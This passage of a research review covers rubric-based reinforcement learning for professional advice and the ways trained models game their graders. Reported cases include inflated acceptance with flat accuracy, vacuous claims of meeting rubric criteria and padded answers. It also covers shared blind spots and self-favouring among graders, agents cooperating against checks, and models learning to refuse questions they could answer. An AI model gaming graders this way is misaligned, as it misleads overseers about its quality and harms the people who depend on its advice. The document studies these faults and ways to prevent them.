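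Raising the ambulance probability adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the group's weight per unit of probability, while raising either of the others adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With additive scoring, each of the three would add one third. Grouping therefore rewards improvement on the missing piece 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on something the model already does well.

The same formula also gives the model little reward for improving when it rarely meets the criteria. If it meets each of the three criteria with probability 0.2, raising one of those probabilities increases the expected reward by only 0.04 times that increase. When the team put all criteria into one group, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

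ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physician criteria and 35.0 on coverage, both better than additive scoring. Its answer to the parent of the feverish baby was about half as long and met both criteria. Removing the failure clauses lowered the physician criteria score to 34.5. Giving partial credit within a group produced 36.3, so all-or-nothing verdicts don't seem essential. Holistic scoring did as well as ProRubric and didn't require rewriting the rubric.

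But 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The score still adds the groups' points together, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing others. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent. The average ProRubric answer was still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Of the two rubric-free graders, one preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained model in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while the other preferred the untrained model in 80 percent.

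*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, much as Intuit's safety gate does for financial advice.

### Credit for a step without its foundation

Additive scoring can also reward a conclusion when the reasoning it depends on is missing or wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a normal potassium level of 3.9. One criterion requires the answer to explain that the level is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium probably isn't the main cause of the symptoms. If an answer wrongly calls the level low but still reaches that conclusion, a grader applying both criteria correctly will give it credit for the second.

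Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation. A legal answer could likewise earn points for calculating damages after naming the wrong party as liable.

Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria depend on which before training starts. If $p_i$ is the grader's probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, the adjusted probability is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

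The product runs over the criteria $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on. $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails, which is 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.1 that the answer explains the normal level and 0.9 that it draws the right conclusion. With a strong dependency, the conclusion counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25 instead of 0.9.

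In training with Qwen2.5-7B, replacing additive scoring with GEAR raised the score on a HealthBench test set from 56.7 to 62.9. On PLawBench, a benchmark of legal case analysis, the score rose from 68.4 to 75.2, though the test had only 50 cases. Randomly chosen dependencies gave no benefit. GEAR can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric, and these scores come from the same kind of rubric as the training reward, so they don't show whether the advice improved in ways the rubric leaves out.

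A stricter version, which removed all credit for a criterion if one it depended on failed, scored 54.6 in medicine and 65.0 in law, worse than simple addition. A likely reason this differs from ProRubric's results is that the strict version relies on separate verdicts, so wrongly rejecting one early step also removes credit for everything that depends on it. ProRubric's grader reads the whole group and makes one judgement.

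Some dependencies can also remove a penalty that should apply. In one of Lv and colleagues' examples, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy depends on another criterion, that the answer mentions the pregnancy. For this kind of dependency, $\lambda$ is 0, so under the formula as it stands, an answer that ignores the pregnancy and recommends the drug would avoid the penalty, although it is probably the most dangerous answer.

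### Missing penalties or addition?

The case for addition has better evidence, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed the scoring method and observed the effect, while Mahmoud and colleagues mainly report correlations. Science rubrics, which include negative weights, also failed to prevent a decline.

Adding up points doesn't by itself explain why important advice gets buried. An additive rubric gives points for both the advice to call an ambulance and the reminders, so a model would score highest by including both. Their order doesn't affect the score unless the rubric deducts points for burying the ambulance advice.

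Another experiment in the same study supports this. The team added one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person who asked. With additive scoring, this raised the score on the physician criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The score rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with holistic scoring. The benefits largely add up, so both faults probably contribute. But the new criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria check, so some of the gain comes from training on what the test measures. Even the best combination still scored 10 points below the untrained model.

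The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic. A grader that scores a group of criteria, or a whole rubric, together has a different task from one that gives a verdict on each item. It may detect that an answer is rambling or unclear, and some of the benefit credited to grouping may come from this more careful reading.

The size of the decline is also uncertain, because language models scored the answers on the physician criteria and the result depends on which model did the grading. Scores fell by more than half after training when the grader was DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from 54.1 to 26.0) or GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4). The drop was moderate, from 78.0 to 69.8, when the grader came from the same family as the training grader.

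DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a macro-F1 of 0.62 on HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on one theme, complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. The verdicts cover answers from ordinary models, not 11,000-character answers from a model trained on a rubric.

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria but didn't compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They might value the trained model's extra coverage more than these graders do, because the untrained model's short answers met few of the criteria written for each conversation.

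## Can a grader and the model it trains share the same errors?

Yes, they can. In experiments with school mathematics, graders accepted wrong answers that looked right, and adding graders from other companies helped little. In experiments with factual questions, when a grader wrongly rejected one kind of correct answer, the model it trained stopped giving that kind of answer. The evidence from medicine is thinner and more mixed, and none of these experiments trained a model to give legal or financial advice.

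### What collusion can mean

The phrase "judge-policy collusion" can refer to four different things:

- A model is too generous when it grades its own answers or those of its own model family.
- The grader and the trained model make the same mistakes, so the grader accepts the model's wrong answers.
- The grader wrongly rejects correct answers of a certain kind, and the model learns to stop giving them.
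- The grader and the model deliberately cooperate to raise the score.

Experiments have shown that models grade their own work generously, share mistakes and inherit rejections. All of these can arise without intent, because models learn from similar text and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The evidence for deliberate cooperation comes from other settings. For example, *PROVE* (2026) describes AI agents that worked together against a check on their work.

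### A model that marks its own mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained the open model Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions.
2. Acting as grader, it accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. An algorithm makes the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.
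4. The updated model goes through the process once more.

Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 questions that had an answer key and that the model had never seen in either role. The share of answers the grader accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy had stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the grader's acceptance rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflated score therefore came from using the grader's verdicts as the reward.

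The gap is so large partly because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a short answer format that left little room for reasoning. A grader can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so its acceptance rate can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length, it got 84 percent right before training, and the gap afterwards was only about 9 points. The acceptance rate wasn't inflated on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and grader, the acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs.

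A separate grader doesn't remove the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of question with fixed graders. In 12 combinations of model and grader, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. In one, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. Training with the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but brought no clear gain for the smaller one, so the graders aren't the only reason for the flat results.

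Wang's results also count against the rule that a grader should come from a different family than the model it trains. Late in training, the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers fooled Qwen2.5-7B 47 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 76 percent and OLMo-2-7B 89 percent. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones, which probably mattered more than its family.

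### Why adding graders may not help

Zhou had other graders mark Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from before and after training. These graders had played no part in the training.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

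Every grader accepted more wrong answers after training, even though the model had trained only on its own verdicts. Requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree was barely better than using Llama alone. The table shows the most favourable of three runs, and the average for the three graders together was 65 percent.

If the three graders' errors were independent, all three would be wrong together 24 percent of the time before training and 47 percent after. The actual figures were 44 and 55 percent. The graders therefore already shared many errors, and training produced more answers that all three misjudge.

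According to Zhou, a grader without the correct answer judges how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three graders accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 10 percent of the others. Each grader then accepts half of all wrong answers. Because the graders tend to err on the same answers, all three accept about 36.5 percent of wrong answers (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³), compared with 12.5 percent if their errors were independent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept about 73 percent.

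A majority vote would do even worse here, accepting 97 percent of the plausible wrong answers. More generally, Zhou proves that when all the graders respond to plausibility in this way, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower their acceptance rate under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

Using the three graders as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

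Some errors transfer less well. In Wang's experiments, wrong answers that a model had learned to produce to fool the smallest Qwen grader rarely fooled a Llama model, but some of those that fooled larger Qwen graders also fooled it. Combining graders can still be useful when their errors differ, but using graders from three companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that their errors were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. Replacing weak graders with strong ones may therefore make a panel's errors more similar.

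### Shared mistakes in medicine

Medical models also share errors. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes from medical conversations and turned them into questions to see whether other models would repeat them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 3,390 of the mistakes, including 74 percent of those in patient safety and triage but only 3 percent of those in lifestyle advice. These figures depend on automatic judgements of what counts as a mistake, and medical experts validated only 215 of the reproduced ones. When 12 leading models answered the validated questions, there were few that all 12 got wrong.

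*LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each model. The average overlap between two models' lists, the number of cases on both divided by the number on either, was 0.24. *LiveMedBench* describes this as low and concludes that the failures are specific to each model. But an overlap of 0.24 means that two models share about 39 of their 100 worst cases. In a benchmark with 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce about 10. Some of the shared cases may be difficult for any model, but a grader is still little use as a check if it does poorly on the same cases as the model it trains.

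### Making the grader answer first

In mathematics, Zhou found that a grader told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if in doubt still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When the grader had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2 percent. The grader was the same Qwen3-4B model and received the proposed answer in both cases.

Without this step, the proposed answer seems to influence the grader's own working. A grader that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong, which was about 7 percent for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, so it wasn't solving the problems independently, despite its instructions.

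The method also resisted gaming when used as a training reward. In a stricter version, the grader solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. In three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed almost flat.

Writing its own solution before grading helps a grader only if it can do the task. In a programming test, Zhou had graders pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share that worked. Writing a solution first cut this gap from 38 to 23 points for a grader with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

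Professional advice is harder to grade because there is usually no single answer to match. A grader that wrote its own reply first and rejected any that differed would reject good advice. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that the grader might commit to a rubric instead of an answer.

A grader could check some parts of the advice by writing down the relevant facts before it reads a reply, though this is untested. For example, it could write down whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, or how many days a tenant has to answer a court notice, and then check the reply against its answer. This wouldn't help with a criterion such as explaining a risk clearly, or if the grader had the fact wrong.

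An expert's rubric already gives some protection against shared errors if a criterion states the correct dose, but not if the criterion only asks for "an appropriate dose."

Giving the grader the correct answers to a few questions may also prevent training from going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the grader the correct answers to 1 percent of questions prevented the collapse. That result comes from reasoning problems. Medical exam questions also have known answers, but they may be too unlike patients' questions for the benefit to carry over.

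### Self-grading with physicians' rubrics

A model has graded itself successfully in medicine. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hard ones. The model marked its own answers against the physicians' criteria, and because the same model did both jobs, the grader changed as training went on. GPT-4.1 scored the final answers:

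| Training | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.147 |
| Fixed copy of the original model as grader | 0.446 |
| Model grades itself | 0.486 |
| Model grades itself, with more random variation in its verdicts | 0.500 |

The model's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not fall during training, so by that measure it did not become more likely to accept bad answers. Self-grading also cut the time for each training step by 25 to 35 percent.

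The graders behind these apparently opposite results had very different information. Zhou's had only a question and an answer, whereas Ye and colleagues' had about 11 criteria per conversation, written by physicians who knew what a good reply should contain. The rubrics are the most likely reason that self-grading worked for Ye and colleagues, although no experiment has varied only the rubrics.

Before training, the model overrated its own answers on the hard conversations, giving them an average of 0.288, nearly twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. Another model, Kimi-K2, gave the same answers 0.250, so much of the difference was probably general leniency. As with other HealthBench results, the test couldn't detect faults that the criteria leave out. During training, the answers grew longer until they reached the length limit, and their score for communication quality fell.

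### How a grader's doubts pass to the model

A grader can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

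At its normal setting, the grader Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 percent of answers, including many wrong ones, and the models it trained never learned to withhold answers. Yue and Vance therefore made the grader stricter. At the strictest setting, it accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98 of being correct, which were 35 percent of the total. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

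The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the grader rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained model about other former states whose capitals it could name before training. It refused to answer 98 percent of the time, even for the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still named the capitals of nearly all present-day countries.

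The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why. Suppose the model answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once, and the grader gives each "Rome" a reward of 0 and "I don't know" a reward of 0.5. The advantage is about +2.65 for "I don't know" and −0.38 for each "Rome", so training strongly favours refusing. A few such questions with something obvious in common can teach the model to refuse all questions of that kind.

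To confirm that the 12 answers were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts of another strict grader and changed only those 12 by hand. The table shows how often the trained models then refused to name capitals of other former states, which they had known before training:

| Correct training answers rejected | Llama-3.1-8B refuses (%) | Qwen2.5-7B refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31 | 15 |
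| 4 of 12 | 85 | 41 |
| 12 of 12 | 97 | 76 |

Llama still refused 31 percent when the grader rejected none of the 12, which reflects the grader's general strictness. With a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the 12 verdicts raised refusals from 5 to 90 percent.

The usual measures didn't reveal the loss. Models trained with strict graders refused to give 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections, which abstained equally often. But the models trained with strict graders had stopped answering particular kinds of question. A majority vote of five graders didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the models then refused to give 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known.

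The models could still produce the right answers. When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 94 percent of the questions it had refused to answer.

Far less of the grader's knowledge about individual answers passed to the model. Even training with the answer key or the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred on new questions. This is consistent with the exam scores of medical models trained on rubrics, which barely changed. A reward can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so it is a poor way to teach new facts.

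### From lost capitals to lost patients

The same thing could happen with a rare disease or an unusual legal status, though this is an inference. Suppose a dozen training questions come from people with acute porphyria, a rare disorder in which some common drugs can trigger dangerous attacks. A grader that has little information about the disorder might mark correct warnings about specific drugs as wrong. If the rubric also gives credit for referring the patient to a specialist, a reply that says little else loses no points for leaving the warnings out. The model could learn to answer everyone with porphyria that way, even though it could name the drugs to avoid. Likewise, a stateless person who asks about the right to work might only get advice to see a lawyer.

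An average score would barely change, because so few questions concern these people. A multiple-choice exam might not show the loss either, because it forces the model to answer, much as blocking "I don't know" did.

The effect may be smaller for rubric-scored advice than for capitals. Most rubrics have no general reward for declining to answer. A criterion that names the drugs to avoid also means the grader doesn't need to know them already, and in Yue and Vance's experiments, graders that could see the correct answer caused no refusals on questions about former-state capitals. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended advice. They tried one task about refusing requests, but the graders' rejections didn't cluster by category, so the result was inconclusive.

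One recommended check before training is to have the grader score answers known to be right and count how many it rejects for each kind of question. In medicine, a developer could group correct answers by disease and look for any disease where the grader rejects most of them.

A grader can also pass on preferences unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader made to prefer one animal scored meaningless syllables or numbers written by a model. The model's preference shifted towards that animal, compared with a model whose grader preferred another. Reading the output wouldn't reveal this transfer, because the syllables and numbers don't mention animals. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found a similar effect when a biased grader only chose between pairs of answers. Neither experiment shows that a grader's medical or legal opinions spread this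 way.

### Favouring one's own family

In the MedQADE test, apparent self-favouring may have been general leniency. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often a grader wrongly marks failed criteria as met. To correct for general leniency, they divided the grader's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. If a grader wrongly credits 30 percent of failed criteria in its own answers and 20 percent in the others, the ratio is 1.5.

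On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was harder on its own answers than on others'. Of the 12 graders, six clearly favoured their own answers, four were clearly harder on them, and two showed no clear difference. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts on these answers, so they used the majority vote of five large models as the standard. Each of the five model families had a vote, so any preference for their own answers would have affected the standard too, and the true bias may be larger.

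After accounting for how strict each model was overall, GPT-5's scores for its own answers were about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and those of the small Gemma 3 4B were almost 11 points too high. Self-favouring was especially strong on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals, and weaker on following instructions. It was also stronger on negative criteria. This is a concern for medical advice, where emergency referrals and warnings against harmful content matter most.

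Precise criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues also used programming tasks in which each criterion was a software test with a definite result. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but the preference remained in most comparisons of similarly difficult programs. On a test of following instructions, a vote of five graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *ProfBench*, whose rubrics cover finance and consulting as well as science, comes with graders designed to favour themselves less.

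A grader may also favour answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, with no model grading its own. The team compared how different graders treated the same family's answers and found that all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, but only because Qwen's answers were better. Part of the reason for the family bias may be that text from a grader's own family was more predictable to it. Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured effect by 61 percent.

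Developers often use graders from the same family as the model being trained. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, for example, Qwen3-32B grades smaller Qwen3 models on HealthBench. But a grader's preference for its own family may do less harm in training than in a benchmark, because an equal bonus to all of a model's answers cancels out in GRPO.

The bonus matters if some answers get more of it than others. A grader that prefers familiar text could reward the most predictably worded answer, even if another is more accurate. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but haven't tested this. In the *InfiMed-ORBIT* experiments, the trained models were almost equally good whether the grader came from their own family or another, which suggests the effect was small there.

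### Graders trained alongside the model

A fixed grader can become less useful as a model improves, because the remaining differences between answers are subtle. Some developers therefore train part of the grader along with the model. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one model answers questions, a second writes the rubric, and a third applies it. Training alternates between two stages:

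1. The rubric writer reads several of the trained model's answers to a question and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for telling them apart. A grader that never changes applies them, and the rubric writer earns a reward for useful criteria.
2. The improved rubric writer then supplies the criteria for training the model that answers questions.

The rubric writer's reward has two parts. The first is the weighted average of $v(1-v)$ over the rubric's criteria, where $v$ is the share of answers that meet a criterion. This value peaks at 0.25 when half the answers meet the criterion and falls to 0 when all or none do. The first part alone could reward a trivial distinction, such as whether an answer uses bullet points, so the second part rewards rubrics that reproduce the known ranking of a separate set of answers.

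The developers tested whether the rubric writer needs updating as the model trains. After one round of training, an updated rubric writer improved the model on all four writing and chat benchmarks, while the old one produced smaller gains. Qwen3-8B won 67.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday requests, after training with this method, and 58.5 percent after training with fixed rubrics from a much larger model. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, uses a model trained this way to answer search queries. In a live test, people searched more and stayed longer, but neither result shows whether the answers were more accurate.

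The model being trained, the rubric writer and the grader can all be copies of the same model, which makes shared blind spots more likely. If that model doesn't know about a drug interaction, its answers won't mention it, the rubric won't require it, and the grader won't penalize the omission.

The reward for telling answers apart has a related weakness. Suppose all eight replies to the man on warfarin fail to warn against ibuprofen. A criterion that requires this warning would score 0 because it doesn't separate the replies, so this part of the reward discourages the rubric writer from including it. The ranked answers could correct this, but only if they cover such cases and the safer answers are ranked higher. An expert's fixed criterion would at least show that every reply failed.

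Two methods with nearly identical names link the rubric writer and the trained model even more closely. *EvoRubrics* (2026) builds both on the same base model and updates both in every training step. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses a single model to write both answers and criteria, but it keeps the grader and a set of basic criteria fixed, which limits how far the scoring standard can shift to suit the model.

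The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) supports updating the grader along with the model but warns that the two may settle on a new, harder-to-detect form of reward hacking. The risk is greatest if the same training process produces the test scores, since a fault would stop lowering those scores once the rubric writer left it out of the rubric.

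## Which changes to the reward reduce gaming?

Developers can change the grader, the rubric, or which part of the rubric counts at each step. They can also train without a grader. Most of these changes raised benchmark scores by a few points over ordinary rubric training. But language models scored nearly every test, so the results are better evidence about gaming than about the quality of the advice.

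### Two graders instead of one

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions with five graders in turn, always using the same rubrics. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6 to 33.9, compared with 25.7 before training. Their method, RaRE, uses two graders at once:

1. Each grader reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5.
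2. A program reads the probability that the grader gave each of the five ratings, then calculates the average rating $E$ and its variance $V$.
3. The program combines the two averages, giving each grader a weight of $c = 1/(1+V)$. A grader that wavers between ratings counts for less.
4. If the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the answer gets the mean reward of the remaining answers to that question. Its advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

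For answers that RaRE keeps, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

Suppose one grader assigns all its probability to a score of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their average scores are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, slightly above the plain average of 3.5. If the second grader split its probability evenly between 1 and 3 instead, its average would be 2, and RaRE would drop the answer.

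| Training grader | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 36.4 |

Neither a plain average nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single grader. GPT-4o mini also scored this test, but RaRE still led by 2.3 points when a model from another family rescored the answers. Grader fees for a training run were $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone, which produced a score of 33.5.

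The method is sensitive to the threshold for dropping answers. In a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 5 percent of answers raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0, but dropping 2 percent lowered it to 27.3. There is no obvious reason why removing so few answers would do harm, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this variation, and perhaps part of RaRE's lead.

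### Why a second grader helps despite shared blind spots

Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in graders, describe a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A second grader can reduce the noise and expose a bias it doesn't share. If both graders share the bias, they agree, and RaRE keeps the answer.

RaRE's second grader helps mainly by being stricter than the first. Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 answers from later runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The filter dropped about a quarter of them because the graders disagreed, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6 percent of those cases. One answer argued that overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow could be justified, although the rubric required the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

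Suppose a lenient grader wrongly credits 40 of 100 bad answers and a strict one wrongly credits 15, including 12 of the same answers. Dropping the answers on which the graders disagree removes 31 undeserved rewards but leaves 12. The model can still raise its reward by writing more answers like those 12, as happened with three graders in Zhou's mathematics experiments.

Zhou's graders had no rubric, so they had less to disagree about, and Zhou measured correctness rather than rubric scores. RaRE's runs lasted only 100 steps. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the models trained with weak and strong graders were still similar at that point. So RaRE's gain is compatible with the graders sharing blind spots, and longer training might reduce that gain.

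Dropping an answer also doesn't discourage the model from giving it. The bone-marrow answer gets a neutral reward even though it contradicts an essential criterion. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may discard cases where one grader correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed. On 132 HealthBench conversations about emergencies, every trained model they compared scored below the untrained one, including RaRE's, which scored 3.4 points lower.

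Another change is to make the grader look for evidence. *MetaRubric* calls it "vacuous credit" when an answer scores high on a criterion but lacks the required information or action. On medical tasks, training with explicit checks for vacuous credit and changes to the rubric did better than GRPO with fixed rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric but left out the explanation it required. Late in that run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 percent of questions, so the rubric could no longer separate them. The team regraded answers that made these unsupported claims, using a grader that had to quote supporting text.

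Better grading doesn't correct an unbalanced rubric. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so even perfect graders would have favoured answers that covered more. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding a precision objective to reduce reward hacking.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for poor answers that earn full marks before the trained model can find them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats these steps:

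1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault.
4. The grader checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

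The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. For the man on warfarin, an attacker might warn against ibuprofen but recommend naproxen, a similar drug that also raises the risk of bleeding. This answer would get full marks under a rubric that requires only a warning about ibuprofen and an alternative painkiller. The repaired rubric could require that the answer not recommend any painkiller of this type.

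The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and safety. A grader picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time with rubrics repaired by RubricArmor, 70.1 percent with the unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent with the best competing method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults, so having it write an actual flawed answer seems to help a great deal.

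The team trained the models on 2,000 everyday questions and tested them on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as grader. Qwen2.5-7B's average across five types of criteria rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with unrepaired ones. Its communication score also rose, from 52.7 to 56.3, whereas communication got worse in *InfiMed-ORBIT*. HealthBench's physician-written criteria weren't used in training, so these results are better evidence than a second score on rubrics similar to the training ones. But the team didn't measure how much unearned credit the models received, so the link to gaming is indirect.

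Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls to build, but this happens only once. A more serious limit is that the same language model does every job except grading. If the model fails to identify naproxen as risky with warfarin, it is unlikely to write an attack based on that risk, and it may also miss the fault when acting as judge. A clinician could act as judge instead, but the team didn't test this.

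### Adding criteria as the model changes

Some bad behaviors appear only during training, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria at every step. For each question, a language model compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier copy. The language model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, into new criteria and merges duplicates. The grader then applies the remaining new criteria, about eight, along with the original ones.

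Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that an incomplete rubric can cause. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the difference between the ideal update and the actual one is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. New criteria bring the update closer to the ideal only if they capture something that counts toward the true reward.

After training on general questions, Qwen2.5-7B won 46.4 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons when the reward used the original human-written rubrics, and 55.0 percent when it also used the added criteria. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 28.0 and 30.4 percent, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. In a separate run on science and mathematics questions, accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science exam was 36.2 percent with the original rubrics and 38.1 percent with the added criteria.

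This method takes more work than repairing a rubric in advance, because the comparisons continue throughout training and the grader has more criteria to check. The new criteria can also be vague. One rewards an answer for being "concise and focused", which leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. All of them have positive weights, so a harmful habit can keep an answer from earning a bonus but can't lead to a deduction.

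### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead scores answers on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, which changes from step to step. Within a step, it uses the same criteria for all answers to a question so that their scores remain comparable, and it always keeps at least three criteria. Testing uses the full rubric.

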